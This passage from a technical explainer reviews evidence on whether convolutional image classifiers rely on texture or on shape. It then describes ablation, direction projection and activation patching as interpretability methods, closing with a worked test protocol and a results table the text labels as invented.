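| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3 | 61.8 | 86.7 | 94.8 |
| ConvNeXt V2 | 94.9 | 64.7 | 92.5 | 96.9 |

Burgert and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks have no inherent texture bias and rely mainly on local shape. Local shape mattered more than texture in 88% of the 1,000 ImageNet classes. But networks trained on aerial and satellite photographs lost much more accuracy when texture was missing, and several trained on medical images depended strongly on colour.

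However, the two manipulations were not equally strong, which weakens the comparison between shape and texture. By the researchers' own measures, shuffling a 6 × 6 grid left about 18% of the original shape information, while the smoothing filter left about 52% of the texture. Some of the larger loss of accuracy from shuffling is therefore to be expected. Shuffling also creates false edges where the pieces meet.

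Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, tried to put the manipulations on a common scale. They described every image with a fixed set of handcrafted measurements and calculated *J*, the spread between categories divided by the spread within them. The damage done by a manipulation is

$$\text{SDI}=1-\frac{J_{\text{altered}}}{J_{\text{original}}}$$

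If *J* falls from 2.0 to 1.5, for example, the damage is 0.25. Blurring the image reduced texture, and smoothly warping it disrupted shape. Each was applied at many strengths. At equal damage, all five convolutional networks lost more accuracy from blurring than from warping, which suggests that they rely more on texture than on shape.

Matching the damage may not fully explain the opposite result, because Jiang and colleagues also used different manipulations. Even before any matching, four of the five networks lost more accuracy from blurring than from warping at the one pair of settings they report in detail. Blurring also damages shape. At those settings, it cut one measure of contours to 57% of its original value, so fainter outlines may explain some of the lost accuracy.

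Kim and colleagues avoided both conflict and suppression by showing shapes and textures separately. They chose ten categories that people recognise by shape, such as clocks, and ten that people recognise by texture, such as strawberries. On a scale where 0.5 means no preference, ResNet-50 scored 0.49 for texture, compared with 0.77 on the older conflict images. But the shapes and textures belong to different categories, so the result is better evidence of how well the network recognises each cue alone than of how it handles a photograph that contains both.

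The dispute remains open. *ODF-Net*, a November 2026 paper on recognising degraded images, still describes standard convolutional networks as often strongly biased towards local texture. The evidence supports the narrower finding that many of these networks follow texture in repainted images, although the design of the images exaggerates this tendency. With basic training, the networks also depend on local detail far more than people do. Whether that detail counts as texture or local shape depends largely on how the researcher disrupts it. The pieces of a 6 × 6 grid are about 37 pixels wide, so dividing an image this way can split either an eye or a patch of stripes before the pieces are shuffled. Both are mid-level features, so the unresolved question is mostly which mid-level features the networks use.

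### Removing, projecting out and swapping activations

To find out which layer's signal matters, a researcher can alter the activations at one layer, let the later layers run as usual and see how the output changes. Changing the images doesn't show this because it tests the network as a whole.

The simplest intervention is to remove units by setting their activations to zero. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020) does this in a late convolutional layer of a scene-recognition network, where each of the 512 units is a whole feature map. The researchers used training images to rank the units by their importance for telling ski resorts from other scenes, then removed the top ones and tested the network on new images.

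| Maps removed | Accuracy for ski resorts (chance is 50%) | Accuracy over all scenes (chance is 0.27%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| 4 most important | 64.0% | not given |
| 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |

Removing 4% of the maps almost eliminated the network's ability to recognise ski resorts, while accuracy over all scenes fell by less than one point. Judged by overall accuracy alone, these maps would seem hardly to matter. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) similarly finds that removing a single unit rarely changes overall accuracy much but can cause large losses in a few classes.

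This experiment shows that the maps matter for ski resorts, but it does not show which property of the photographs the maps respond to. It could be snow, slopes or people in bright clothing. Controlled images are still needed to tell these apart.

Removing units works poorly when a feature is spread over many units that also carry other features. The alternative is to project out a direction. If *h* is an activation pattern, μ the mean pattern and *v* a vector of length one that points in the feature's direction, the altered pattern is

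$$h'=h-\big((h-\mu)\cdot v\big)\,v$$

Every image then has the same value along *v*, which is the average, and its components orthogonal to *v* are unchanged. If a feature spans several directions, the researcher removes all of them.

Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, show why directions can work when individual units don't. They searched for two separate parts of a layer, one for an image's content and one for its style, which includes texture and colour. When they assigned whole units to the two parts in Swin-Base, a transformer, an image's closest matches in the style part were only 1.1 times as likely to share its style as its closest matches in the content part. When they allowed the parts to be combinations of units, the ratio rose to 16.1. The separation was also clear in VGG networks and ConvNeXts, but not in ResNets,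 where style was hard to recover from any part.

In small recurrent networks, Saha and colleagues also removed each of the two parts separately, and each removal mainly damaged a different task. This pattern, called a double dissociation, is good evidence that the two tasks depend on different signals. They have not yet done the equivalent test on vision models, which would check whether removing the content part impairs object recognition but leaves texture recognition intact.

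Swapping activations, also called activation patching, replaces part of one image's pattern with the corresponding part of another's. *On the Mechanistic Interpretability of Neural Networks for Causality in Bio-statistics* (2025) describes the steps: run the source image and save its activations, run the base image up to the chosen layer, insert the saved values, and continue. If *p* is the probability of the source image's class, the share of the difference that the swap transfers is

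$$\frac{p_{\text{swapped}}-p_{\text{base}}}{p_{\text{source}}-p_{\text{base}}}$$

Suppose a network assigns "zebra" a probability of 0.05 for a photograph of a horse and 0.85 for a copy with stripes. If replacing a few of the original's feature maps with those from the striped copy raises the probability to 0.45, the replacement produces half of the difference.

The swap has to replace only part of a layer. In a network without shortcuts, replacing a whole layer reproduces the source image's output, since the later layers receive nothing else. Ideally, the two images should also differ in only one respect, because a swap between a horse on grass and a zebra on sand could transfer the background.

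Swapping activations between images can reveal information that isn't obvious from the part of the image involved. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) describes an example from a transformer trained to count objects. The researchers replaced the middle-layer activations for the object in a one-object image with those for one object in a two-object image. The answer changed from 1 to 2, although the replaced part still showed one object, so the new activations evidently carried information about the whole image they came from.

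### Unnatural activations and compensation

Interventions can create patterns that no image would produce. Suppose a rectified layer has two units with a mean pattern of (1, 1), and the feature's direction is (0.6, 0.8). Subtracting the mean from the pattern (4, 0), projecting out the feature's direction and adding the mean back gives (3.4, −0.8). Rectified activations can't be negative, so the later layers receive an input that never occurred in training, and any loss of accuracy may be due to that.

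Setting units to zero can cause the same problem if they are normally active for every image. Replacing their activations with the average, or with values from another randomly chosen image, usually keeps them in a more ordinary range. But values that are normal individually can still form an unusual combination. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns of this for swapped values and recommends control swaps of unrelated activations. A researcher can also check whether each altered pattern is further from its nearest natural pattern than natural patterns are from their own nearest neighbours.

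The opposite error is to miss a feature that the network uses. If two units carry the same signal and the next layer responds when either is active, removing only one of them changes nothing. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) found that some features were present in several units, which made the network robust to damage. The network also regained most of its lost accuracy after one round of retraining. Researchers should therefore remove suspected duplicates together and test the network without retraining it.

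### A worked protocol: "this classifier relies on mid-level texture"

Suppose a convolutional network without shortcuts sorts photographs into 20 animal species. Animals with unusual fur score high at layers 3 to 5, so a researcher suspects that the network relies on mid-level texture.

In this claim, "texture" means surface patterns such as stripes and fur, apart from their colour and contrast. "Relies on" means that removing texture lowers accuracy by at least 15 percentage points, and by more than changes to local shape that damage the image equally. The researcher fixes these criteria before seeing any results, and sets aside 400 photographs for the tests.

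1. **From the layer profile to candidate layers.** Make a copy of each photograph in which the animal has another species' texture but the same outline, colours and background. Score the originals and copies against the same comparison set, and measure the distance between each original and its copy. The candidates are the layers where the change of texture has a larger effect in the trained network than in untrained ones, say layers 3 to 5. *Refuted if* the originals and copies have identical patterns at any layer. A small difference does not refute the claim.

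2. **Decoding.** Train a decoder to identify the texture at each candidate layer, and test it on outlines that were not in its training images, so that it can't use outline as a substitute. Success shows only that texture is available. *Refuted, for practical purposes, if* even a flexible decoder with ample training data stays at chance at one or more of these layers.

3. **Controlled images.** Suppress texture in one set of copies and disrupt local shape in another, matching the damage as Jiang and colleagues did, and repeat with a second pair of manipulations. *Refuted if* suppressing texture costs less than 15 points, or if disrupting local shape costs as much or more. If the two pairs of manipulations disagree, the result is undecided.

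A further set of copies tests the "mid-level" part of the claim by replacing the fur with noise that has the same colours, contrast and fineness of detail. The claim is refuted if accuracy stays close to its original level, because low-level properties of the fur are then enough. Conflict images, with the texture confined to the animal, are a useful addition, but answers that follow the outline would not refute the claim, because texture could still matter when texture and outline agree.

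4. **Intervention.** Use separate photographs to find the directions that carry texture at layers 3 to 5, then set the patterns to their average values along those directions. As a control, do the same with random directions that account for equal variance. *Refuted, for these layers, if* removing texture does no more damage than the control, even when the researcher removes it from all three layers at once.

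The last step should also include the photographs with suppressed texture. They have little texture, so removing the texture directions should hardly affect accuracy on them. If accuracy on them also falls sharply, the intervention is probably disrupting the network in general, and the result is not evidence that the model uses texture.

The following invented results would support the claim.

| Change at layers 3 to 5 | Accuracy, ordinary photographs | Accuracy, texture suppressed |
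|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 52% |
| Texture directions removed | 56% | 50% |
| Random directions removed | 77% | 51% |

Suppressing texture in the images lowers accuracy by 28 points. On ordinary photographs, removing the texture directions lowers accuracy by 24 points, while removing the random directions lowers it by 3. With 400 photographs, each accuracy has a standard error of at most 2.5 points, so the 21-point gap is unlikely to be due to chance. If removing the random directions had also lowered accuracy to 56%, the researcher would have to drop the claim about layers 3 to 5, but the tests with controlled images would still show that the output depends on texture.
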